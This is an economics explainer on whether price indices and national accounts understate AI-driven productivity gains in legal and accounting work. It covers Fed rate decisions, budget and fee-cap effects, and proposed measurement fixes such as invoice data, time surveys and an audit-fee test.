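Money and Banking recommends that the Fed move in small steps until the evidence improves, then act decisively. It also suggests setting rates based on changes in economic activity, because that doesn't require an estimate of the level of potential output. Such a rule would still go wrong if the Fed misjudged the economy's trend growth rate.

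### What the Fed has done

As chairman, Warsh has not made the bet. At his first meeting, in June 2026, the Fed held rates steady and he announced five task forces, as the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026) reported. The leaders of the task force on productivity and jobs, listed in the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. All three have ties to companies that profit from AI. Another task force, described in the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026), is looking for more accurate and timely economic data.

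In August, Warsh said the task forces' recommendations would not affect current decisions. He kept part of his earlier argument, warning against policy based on stale data and noting that the Fed can only infer what is happening to supply. But he said the Fed's main focus should be on prices.

The Fed then voted unanimously in September to raise rates by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). It held them at 3¾ to 4 percent in October, although two members wanted another rise (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Warsh said that day that productivity growth was strong and inflation was too high (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). He has also said that the strong productivity growth predates any gains from AI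 adoption (Newsquawk, *Fed Chair Warsh says if we get policy right and we will*).

In November, Warsh told a Fed conference on AI that growth could settle well above its long-run average if the technology speeds up innovation. But *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he gave more attention than before to the risks, including job losses and a fall in share prices. By then, many of his colleagues had signalled support for further rate rises.

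### Budgets

Government revenue depends on money received. A law firm that charges $4,000 for a contract review owes the same tax whichever deflator the statisticians use. The ratio of debt to GDP doesn't depend on the deflator either, because both are measured in current money.

A deflator error can still affect budget forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in Britain estimate potential growth in real output and combine it with an inflation forecast to project GDP in money terms. Suppose true real growth and true inflation are both 2 percent, but the accounts show real growth of 1.88 percent and inflation of 2.12 percent. Money GDP grows by about 4 percent either way, so a forecaster who uses both official figures still gets the right total.

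A forecaster who uses measured real growth of 1.88 percent but assumes that the central bank will bring inflation back to 2 percent projects money GDP growth of 3.88 percent a year. After ten years, projected money GDP is 1.2 percent lower than at 4 percent growth, and debt that would have been 100 percent of GDP is projected at 101.2 percent. This projection could turn out to be right, because if the central bank did push measured inflation down to 2 percent, true inflation would be 1.88 percent and money GDP would grow more slowly.

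If the CBO or OBR based its allowance for AI on official productivity figures, it would leave out any gains those figures miss. This would distort estimates of future living standards more than debt projections.

A consumer price index that overstates inflation also raises payments tied to it. If the overstatement were 0.05 percentage points a year, a pension of $2,000 a month would be about $10 a month too high after ten years.

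Unlike a deflator error, a real fall in fees changes tax revenue. If AI cuts a corporate client's bill from $4,000 to $2,000, the lawyers earn $2,000 less and the client makes $2,000 more profit. If the lawyers pay tax at 35 percent and the company at 21 percent, the tax on that money falls from $700 to $420. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labour's share of income by 2030 to fall several points further with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, according to Money and Banking. Governments that tax wages more heavily than profits would lose revenue from such a shift even if output grew quickly.

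The AI boom may already be affecting government budgets through interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record that yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Market commentators cited heavy private borrowing for AI infrastructure as one of several reasons. When government debt equals GDP, each rise of 0.1 percentage points in the average interest rate on that debt adds 0.1 percent of GDP to annual interest costs.

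### Rules tied to the price of legal work

Some rules and contracts depend on the price index for a single industry, so an error in that index changes what people pay. In 2023 New Mexico reviewed its limit on lawyers' fees in workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work. The limit had been $22,500 per claim since June 2013.

The New Mexico Workers' Compensation Administration's *Assessment of NMSA 52-1-54 Values Using Inflation Indices* (2023) used the producer price index for legal services to update the limit. The index had risen 45.5 percent, from 188.0 to 273.6, by October 2023, which would raise the limit to $32,745. The agency rounded this to $32,750 and noted that it was not recommending a change to the law.

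If the index had overstated price growth by one point a year, the correct limit would have been about $29,500. Researchers estimated a bias of roughly that size for time-based pricing before AI, and AI could widen the gap. Suppose a claim took 75 hours at $300 an hour in 2013, for a total of $22,500. If rates rose 45.5 percent and AI cut the work to 60 hours, the same claim would cost about $26,200, but the limit would be $32,745. A judge sets the fee in each case, so the higher limit matters only where fees rise with it. Where they do, the injured worker usually bears part of the increase, because workers usually pay half of their own lawyer's fee.

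The choice of index can matter more than the index's bias. A $22,500 limit set in April 2022 would have reached about $32,400 by April 2026 if it had followed BLS's index for business legal work, and about $25,500 if it had followed the index for other legal services.

New Mexico's agency also updated a $3,000 limit on the money that employers must advance for discovery, the gathering of evidence before a hearing. It used the consumer price index for legal services, which rose from 221.8 in June 2003 to 456.1 in September 2023. The result was $6,170. (The agency gives the increase as 83.2 percent, but its index values give 106 percent, which matches the dollar figure.) The previous value in the agency's table, 424.8, would have given about $5,750, so one new reading added more than $400.

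Private contracts have the same weakness. A company that agreed in April 2022 to pay a law firm $100,000 a year, adjusted by the business legal index, would be paying about $144,000 four years later, even if AI had shortened the work. BLS includes flat fees in its legal index, so if the firm were in the sample, its higher fee would help raise the index again.

### Forecasts fitted to official productivity

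Forecasters rely heavily on past official figures. Williams finds that a simple statistical filter, which updates the estimated trend a little with each new productivity figure, closely reproduces professional forecasts over the past 35 years. A forecast made this way would miss any gain that never enters the official data. It would be too low by the amount of hidden GDP growth, which is 0.12 percentage points a year in the middle case and 0.33 in the highest.

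A model that compares industries could be even more wrong. Suppose each 10 points of AI use actually adds one point to an industry's productivity growth. Lawyers use AI for 40 percent of their work and gain 4 points, while other industries use it for 10 percent and gain 1 point. If the legal price index hides half of the lawyers' gain, and a little of the hidden part shows up as growth in their clients' industries, the official gains are 2 points for lawyers and 1.1 points for the other industries. Fitting the model to those figures gives an estimate of only 0.3 points of growth for each 10 points of AI use. If the index hid the whole gain, the estimate would be negative, implying that AI lowers productivity.

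A forecaster who then applied the 0.3 to the whole economy would also underestimate AI's effect in factories and shops, where the price indices may be sound. If AI were going to add 0.5 percentage points a year to national growth, the model would predict 0.15. That error of 0.35 points is about three times the middle estimate of the hidden growth. Fitting the model only to industries with reliable price indices would avoid this problem, though the gains wrongly credited to clients would still distort the estimate slightly.

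Even the larger error is modest next to the disagreement among economists. According to Money and Banking, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect annual productivity growth by 2050 of 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 3 percent if it is moderate and 4 percent if it is rapid. They gave the rapid case a probability of 14 percent. Disagreement about how AI's abilities will affect the economy accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in their forecasts for 2030, roughly 50 times as much as disagreement about what those abilities will be.

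Whether forecasters should correct for hidden gains depends on what they are forecasting. Next year's published GDP figure will omit the gains, as this year's does, so forecasters predicting that figure should leave them out. Forecasters estimating how well off people will be, or how much the economy can supply, should try to include them.

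## How the gains could be measured

Forecasters who want to allow for hidden gains can't get an estimate of them from the official figures. Statistical offices could collect better price data, measure output by counting finished jobs instead of deflating fees, or create new accounts and surveys for AI. Only the first two would change the measured productivity of lawyers and accountants.

| Remedy | What it would catch | Main cost | How it fails |
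|---|---|---|---|
| Model pricing with hours re-estimated every year | Time saved on a defined job, whoever keeps the saving | Time of experienced staff at the firms | Firms guess the new hours |
| Asking firms directly how much prices changed | Fee cuts, including at the switch to fixed fees | A question on an existing form | Firms report the change in their hourly rate |
| Prices from clients' electronic invoices | What clients paid, including savings from changing firms | Agreements with clients and software companies | The mix of work changes, and households are missing |
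| Counts of finished jobs | Output, without any price index | Little where public bodies already keep records | Jobs get harder or easier |
| An AI account | Investment in AI, and its production and use | Specialist statisticians | It inherits the industry price indices |
| Surveys of tasks and time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Large, frequent surveys | People misreport their time |

### Better prices

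The most direct fix would be to extend model pricing to business legal work and have firms re-estimate a job's hours on a fixed date each year. BLS already lets consulting firms update the hours, but only when they notice a change. If AI cuts the hours for a job by 2 percent a year, an annual re-estimate records each cut in the year it happens. A firm that waits five years reports a single 9.6 percent fall, so productivity appears to jump in a year when nothing unusual happened.

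The estimates would be better if firms worked from timesheets. A statistical office could ask for the hours spent on a recent job similar to the model job, split into research, drafting and checking, and ask the firm to explain any difference from its estimate. If 200 law firms each re-estimated four jobs a year, and each job took three hours, the work would take 2,400 hours, a little more than one lawyer's working year. That is little time for the economy as a whole, but it is a burden on the partners who have to do it, and firms can refuse or copy last year's answer.

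Under a Dutch proposal called direct inquiry, the statistical office would ask firms how much their prices had changed. This could work where model pricing is difficult. When the contract review moves from a $4,000 bill for hourly work to a $2,500 fixed fee, a firm can report a 37.5 percent cut, and the statistician doesn't have to splice the new fee into the index. But a billing manager who thinks of the fee per hour, which rose from $400 to $500, may report a 25 percent increase, and one who looks at the standard rate may report no change. The office would have to name a job and ask what the client paid for it, and even then it would have no document to check the answer against.

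Clients' records would avoid that problem. Many large companies require their outside lawyers to submit electronic bills that list the hours, the rate and a code for the type of work on each line. A statistical office with access to these bills could track the total fee for a routine lease or trademark filing without sending law firms another form. It could also detect when a company moves the same type of work from a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour to one who charges $600, which an index that follows each firm's own rates misses.

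The invoices cover only companies that use such software, so they would not cover divorces or wills. The data also belong to the clients and are confidential. Thomson Reuters already compiles rates from corporate billing systems, so the technical obstacle is small. But an official index would depend on private companies continuing to supply the data. The mix of work would also change as in-house teams kept the simple matters. Statisticians would have to compare fees within each kind of matter, because the average fee could rise while every price fell.

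### Counting finished work

Statisticians could measure output without a price index by counting audits completed, tax returns filed or standard contracts reviewed. Tax authorities and company registries already hold some of these numbers. Because the counts don't depend on the fees that firms report, they are also a useful check on any deflator.

The main problem is adjusting for the difficulty of the work. Suppose accountants prepare 700 simple tax returns at $200 each and 300 complex ones at $1,000. The next year, 300 of the clients with simple returns switch to a chatbot, and the accountants take on 50 more complex returns. Their total hours fall from 2,200 to 1,900.

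| | Last year | This year | Change | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 1,000 | 750 | −25% | −13% |
| Returns weighted by last year's fees | $440,000 | $430,000 | −2.3% | +13% |

Productivity falls by 13 percent in the raw count and rises by 13 percent in the weighted count. The weights adjust for a shift between simple and complex returns, but not for complex returns becoming more complex. If the accountants lose the easiest cases in both groups, even the weighted count is too low.

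Counts can also mislead, as in the dispute over BLS's figures for bank loans and deposits. Legal work is less suited to counting, because a firm can produce more documents without doing more for the client, as the growth in court filings showed. Property transfers, standard company filings and audits are the best candidates for counting, while most corporate advice would still have to be measured using prices.

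### What an AI account would show

Britain's ONS is building an account of AI's place in the economy. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from September 2026, explains that existing statistics don't show AI in enough detail to isolate its effect. The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI, but it still has to settle what counts as AI, where the data will come from, and which country's economy a given AI asset belongs to. The work doesn't yet have the status of official statistics.

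ONS's *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) defines a thematic account as one that breaks up and rearranges items already in the national accounts to make a hidden activity visible. The AI account is meant to track AI investment, production and use. If a British law firm spends £100,000 on AI, the account might separate that sum from the firm's other software costs. But it takes the firm's output and the deflator from the national accounts. If the legal price index follows hourly rates, the gain from faster contract review will be missing from the thematic account too. ONS lists the link between AI adoption and productivity as something it still needs to understand better.

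The industry classification also hides AI activity. ONS assigns each business to the industry of its main activity, so a data centre owned by a property company can be counted under real estate. A new classification won't solve this problem, and ONS won't use it in the national accounts before 2031.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the new international standard, makes larger changes. It treats AI as a distinct type of software, according to Coyle and Poquiz, and counts data as an asset for the first time. Britain still follows the 2008 version, which doesn't mention AI. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* estimates that British organisations invested £287–303 billion in data that year, equal to 11 to 12 percent of the economy's value added. Three industry groups, which include professional, scientific and technical firms, together account for about 45 percent of that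 investment. The investment total isn't an estimate of how much GDP would rise, and ONS doesn't yet have its own figures.

Counting data as investment would still not reveal a gain in professional work, because the standard values data by the cost of producing it. If AI lets a law firm compile the same library of contract clauses with half the staff time, the recorded investment falls by roughly half. European rules already penalise input-cost price indices for this fault. Coyle and Poquiz add that training data becomes more valuable as the models built on it improve, which a cost-based value doesn't reflect.

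### The size of the AI industry

Korinek and McKelvey propose measuring AI as though it were a separate country trading with the rest of the economy. They estimate how many hours AI chips ran from data centres' electricity use and the power needs of each kind of chip, then multiply those hours by rental prices to get $219 billion of American AI computing in 2025. Nobody publishes how much of this computing goes into developing models and how much into answering users' requests, so they assume an even split, about $110 billion each.

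They multiply the computing for users by 1.5, to allow for AI companies' margins, and get $164 billion. Then they subtract what the AI "country" buys from outside:

AI output in 2025 = 110 (model development) + 164 (services to users) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (engineers' pay) − 0.4 (data-centre staff) ≈ $250 billion

The estimate that AI output grew more than 2,000 percent a year depends on adjusting for quality. The price of processing text with a model of given ability fell about 97 percent a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long, so the price of an answer fell about 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much, and spending rose 2.4-fold, so services to users grew about 39-fold. Model development grew about ninefold. The average of the two is a 24-fold increase, or growth of nearly 2,300 percent.

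These figures measure the supply of AI. If a law firm runs ten times as much text through a model and completes the same number of contract reviews, AI output rises tenfold and legal productivity doesn't change. Korinek and McKelvey's results show how far supply can differ from value. Their estimate of AI output for 2025 is about $31 trillion in 2023 prices, more than the entire American economy produced in 2023. They don't claim that the headline GDP figures are materially wrong today. As an upper bound, they calculate that GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the improvement had passed into final output.

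Their method has an advantage over counting sales because it includes the computing behind free chatbots. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* takes the more usual approach and puts the revenue of Britain's 5,800 AI companies at £23.9 billion and their value added at £11.8 billion. Like the American estimate, it does not measure the productivity of the firms that buy AI products. Still, a good measure of AI use by industry would help researchers test whether productivity grew faster among heavy users, provided they measured productivity properly.

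### Asking about tasks and time

Coyle and Poquiz argue that tables of purchases and sales can't show how a technology changes the way people work. If such tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Occupation statistics can miss similar changes. A newspaper that uses AI for routine articles may still employ people classified as journalists who now mostly edit and check facts.

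Labour force surveys could ask people what tasks they do, how long they spend on each and what technology they use. Audits of firms' workflows could also help, as could measures of how long it takes to produce a unit of output. For services such as health and education, statisticians could measure outcomes, because results may improve without an increase in the number of treatments or lessons. Technology companies could share useful records in anonymised form, such as when people use an AI tool and for how long.

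For contract reviews, the key measure would be hours per review. Suppose a survey finds that reviews took 20 percent of lawyers' time before AI and take 12 percent now. If the number of reviews is unchanged, the time per review has fallen 40 percent. If lawyers now do 10 percent more reviews, it has fallen about 45 percent. A time survey therefore needs to be paired with a count of reviews, and lawyers need to answer it honestly. Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge that existing time-use surveys are infrequent, imprecise and unconnected to production statistics.

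Existing government surveys of AI adoption are more limited. ONS reported in July 2026 that the share of British businesses with ten or more staff using AI had risen from about 12 percent in late 2023 to about 35 percent, while the average number of AI technologies per adopting business had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. Neither figure measures how much work businesses do with AI. Coyle and Poquiz also compared two earlier British surveys. Both found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but the share that thought AI didn't apply to them was 60 percent in one and 51 percent in the other.

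The British government's latest survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), also covers spending on AI, how often firms use it, and its effect on operating costs and productivity. The spending data would help show which firms rely on AI most. But the productivity answers are managers' impressions, and managers have tended to perceive larger gains than researchers could measure.

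### What the agencies can afford

Statistical offices would have to do all this while struggling to maintain the figures they already publish. In March 2025, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) paused publication of its producer price indices because of a basic error. The office says it updated the weights every year but kept using 2010 base prices instead of updating them to match.

Suppose clients spend equal amounts on two services. The price of the first has doubled since 2010, and the price of the second has not changed. If the first price now rises 10 percent and the second stays the same, the index should rise 5 percent. But if the index is a simple average of prices set to 100 in 2010, the first service counts as 200 and the second as 100, so the index goes from 150 to 160 and rises 6.7 percent. This method gives too much weight to the services whose prices have risen most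 since 2010.

The error affected data from December 2013 and had its largest effects on annual inflation in 2022 and 2023. ONS resumed publication on 22 October 2025, almost seven months after pausing it. RTÉ reported that when ONS announced the problem, it said output figures for services, manufacturing and construction might be revised, but it expected no notable change to the overall picture. In July 2026 ONS was still working to regain official accreditation for producer prices.

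The ONS has stopped some other work to help fund repairs to its core statistics. In June 2025, Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review* reported that closing a data programme and moving staff would bring £10 million over two years and about 150 skilled posts to core statistics. The ONS has also cut back its wellbeing statistics and ended its analysis of the night-time economy, according to Daily Research News.

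Household surveys, which supply the data on hours worked for productivity figures, are short of staff too. ONS (2026) reported in July that it had 832 face-to-face interviewers and needed at least 875, a number it expected to reach by October. Response to its main labour survey had recovered to roughly the 2019 level, but in May a systems error assigned too many telephone interviewers to the survey's planned replacement, and response fell for more than five weeks.

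The same report lists the AI account among the year's major deliverables. It also commits the office to better service-sector data in this year's GDP accounts and a switch to the new hours method for headline productivity. The list mentions price systems only in general terms and doesn't include pricing professional work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK* warns that concentrating on past failures could leave the statistics unprepared for AI. That worry is fair, but a new method for pricing lawyers' work would help little if the office then combined the prices wrongly.

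The US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing output and productivity for accounting firms in June 2026, so anyone testing for gains in the US industry would first have to rebuild the series. A statistical office short of staff would do best to start with existing records and a service that clients buy every year.

### A test on company audits

British company audits fit that description. Large companies have to disclose in their annual accounts what they pay their auditors, so a researcher can follow the fee for the same client's audit from year to year. Larger accountancy firms already report their hourly rates for audit work to ONS. The missed gain is then:

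missed gain = growth in the official audit price − growth in the fee for the same audit

For a firm whose price follows its hourly rate, the gap equals the fall in hours per audit, whoever keeps the saving.

The official index probably already had a gap before AI, so the test has to compare the periods before and after. The figures below, in percent a year, are invented to illustrate each possible result.

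| | 2017–22 | 2023–26, if AI gains are hidden | 2023–26, if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official audit price | +4 | +6 | +5 |
| Fee for the same audit | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Gap | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hours per audit | −1 | −3 | −1 |

In the middle column, the statistics understate productivity growth by two percentage points a year more than they used to. In the last column, they understate it by the same amount as before, so there is no hidden AI gain.

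Hours per audit serve as a check, and they have to come from the firms' timesheets. If the gap widened but hours per audit didn't fall, something else would be wrong with the index. The timesheets must include staff abroad, or sending work to a cheaper office overseas would look like a saving from AI. Researchers would also have to allow for clients that had grown or merged, and for new auditing rules that added work. Inspection results from the audit regulator could show whether faster audits were also worse.

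The test also needs the total hours of audit staff. If the saved time turned into slack, the gap would widen even though nobody produced more per hour worked. A researcher would divide audit revenue by the matched fee index, then by total hours, and check whether the result had grown faster since 2023 while the official figure had not. For the industry as a whole, one could start with *Labour productivity estimates* (2025), a Productivity Institute paper that uses public data to estimate productivity in 184 British industries, more than twice as many as official datasets cover. The industry breakdown of the new ONS hours series, promised for the spring, would improve the hours data.

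To attribute the gain to AI, researchers would need to show that the gap widens most at the firms that use AI most, and that those firms weren't already pulling ahead before 2023. That comparison requires data on each firm's AI spending, since nearly every large accountancy firm would now say it uses the technology.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If the change in an individual audit's fee typically differs from the average change by about 15 percentage points, 1,000 matched audits would give one year's average to within about 0.9 points, and three years of data would give it to within about 0.5. That would be enough to detect an extra gap of two points a year. An extra gap of one point, which a 3 percent saving spread over three years would produce, would be close to the limit of what could be detected once the official index's own sampling error was included.
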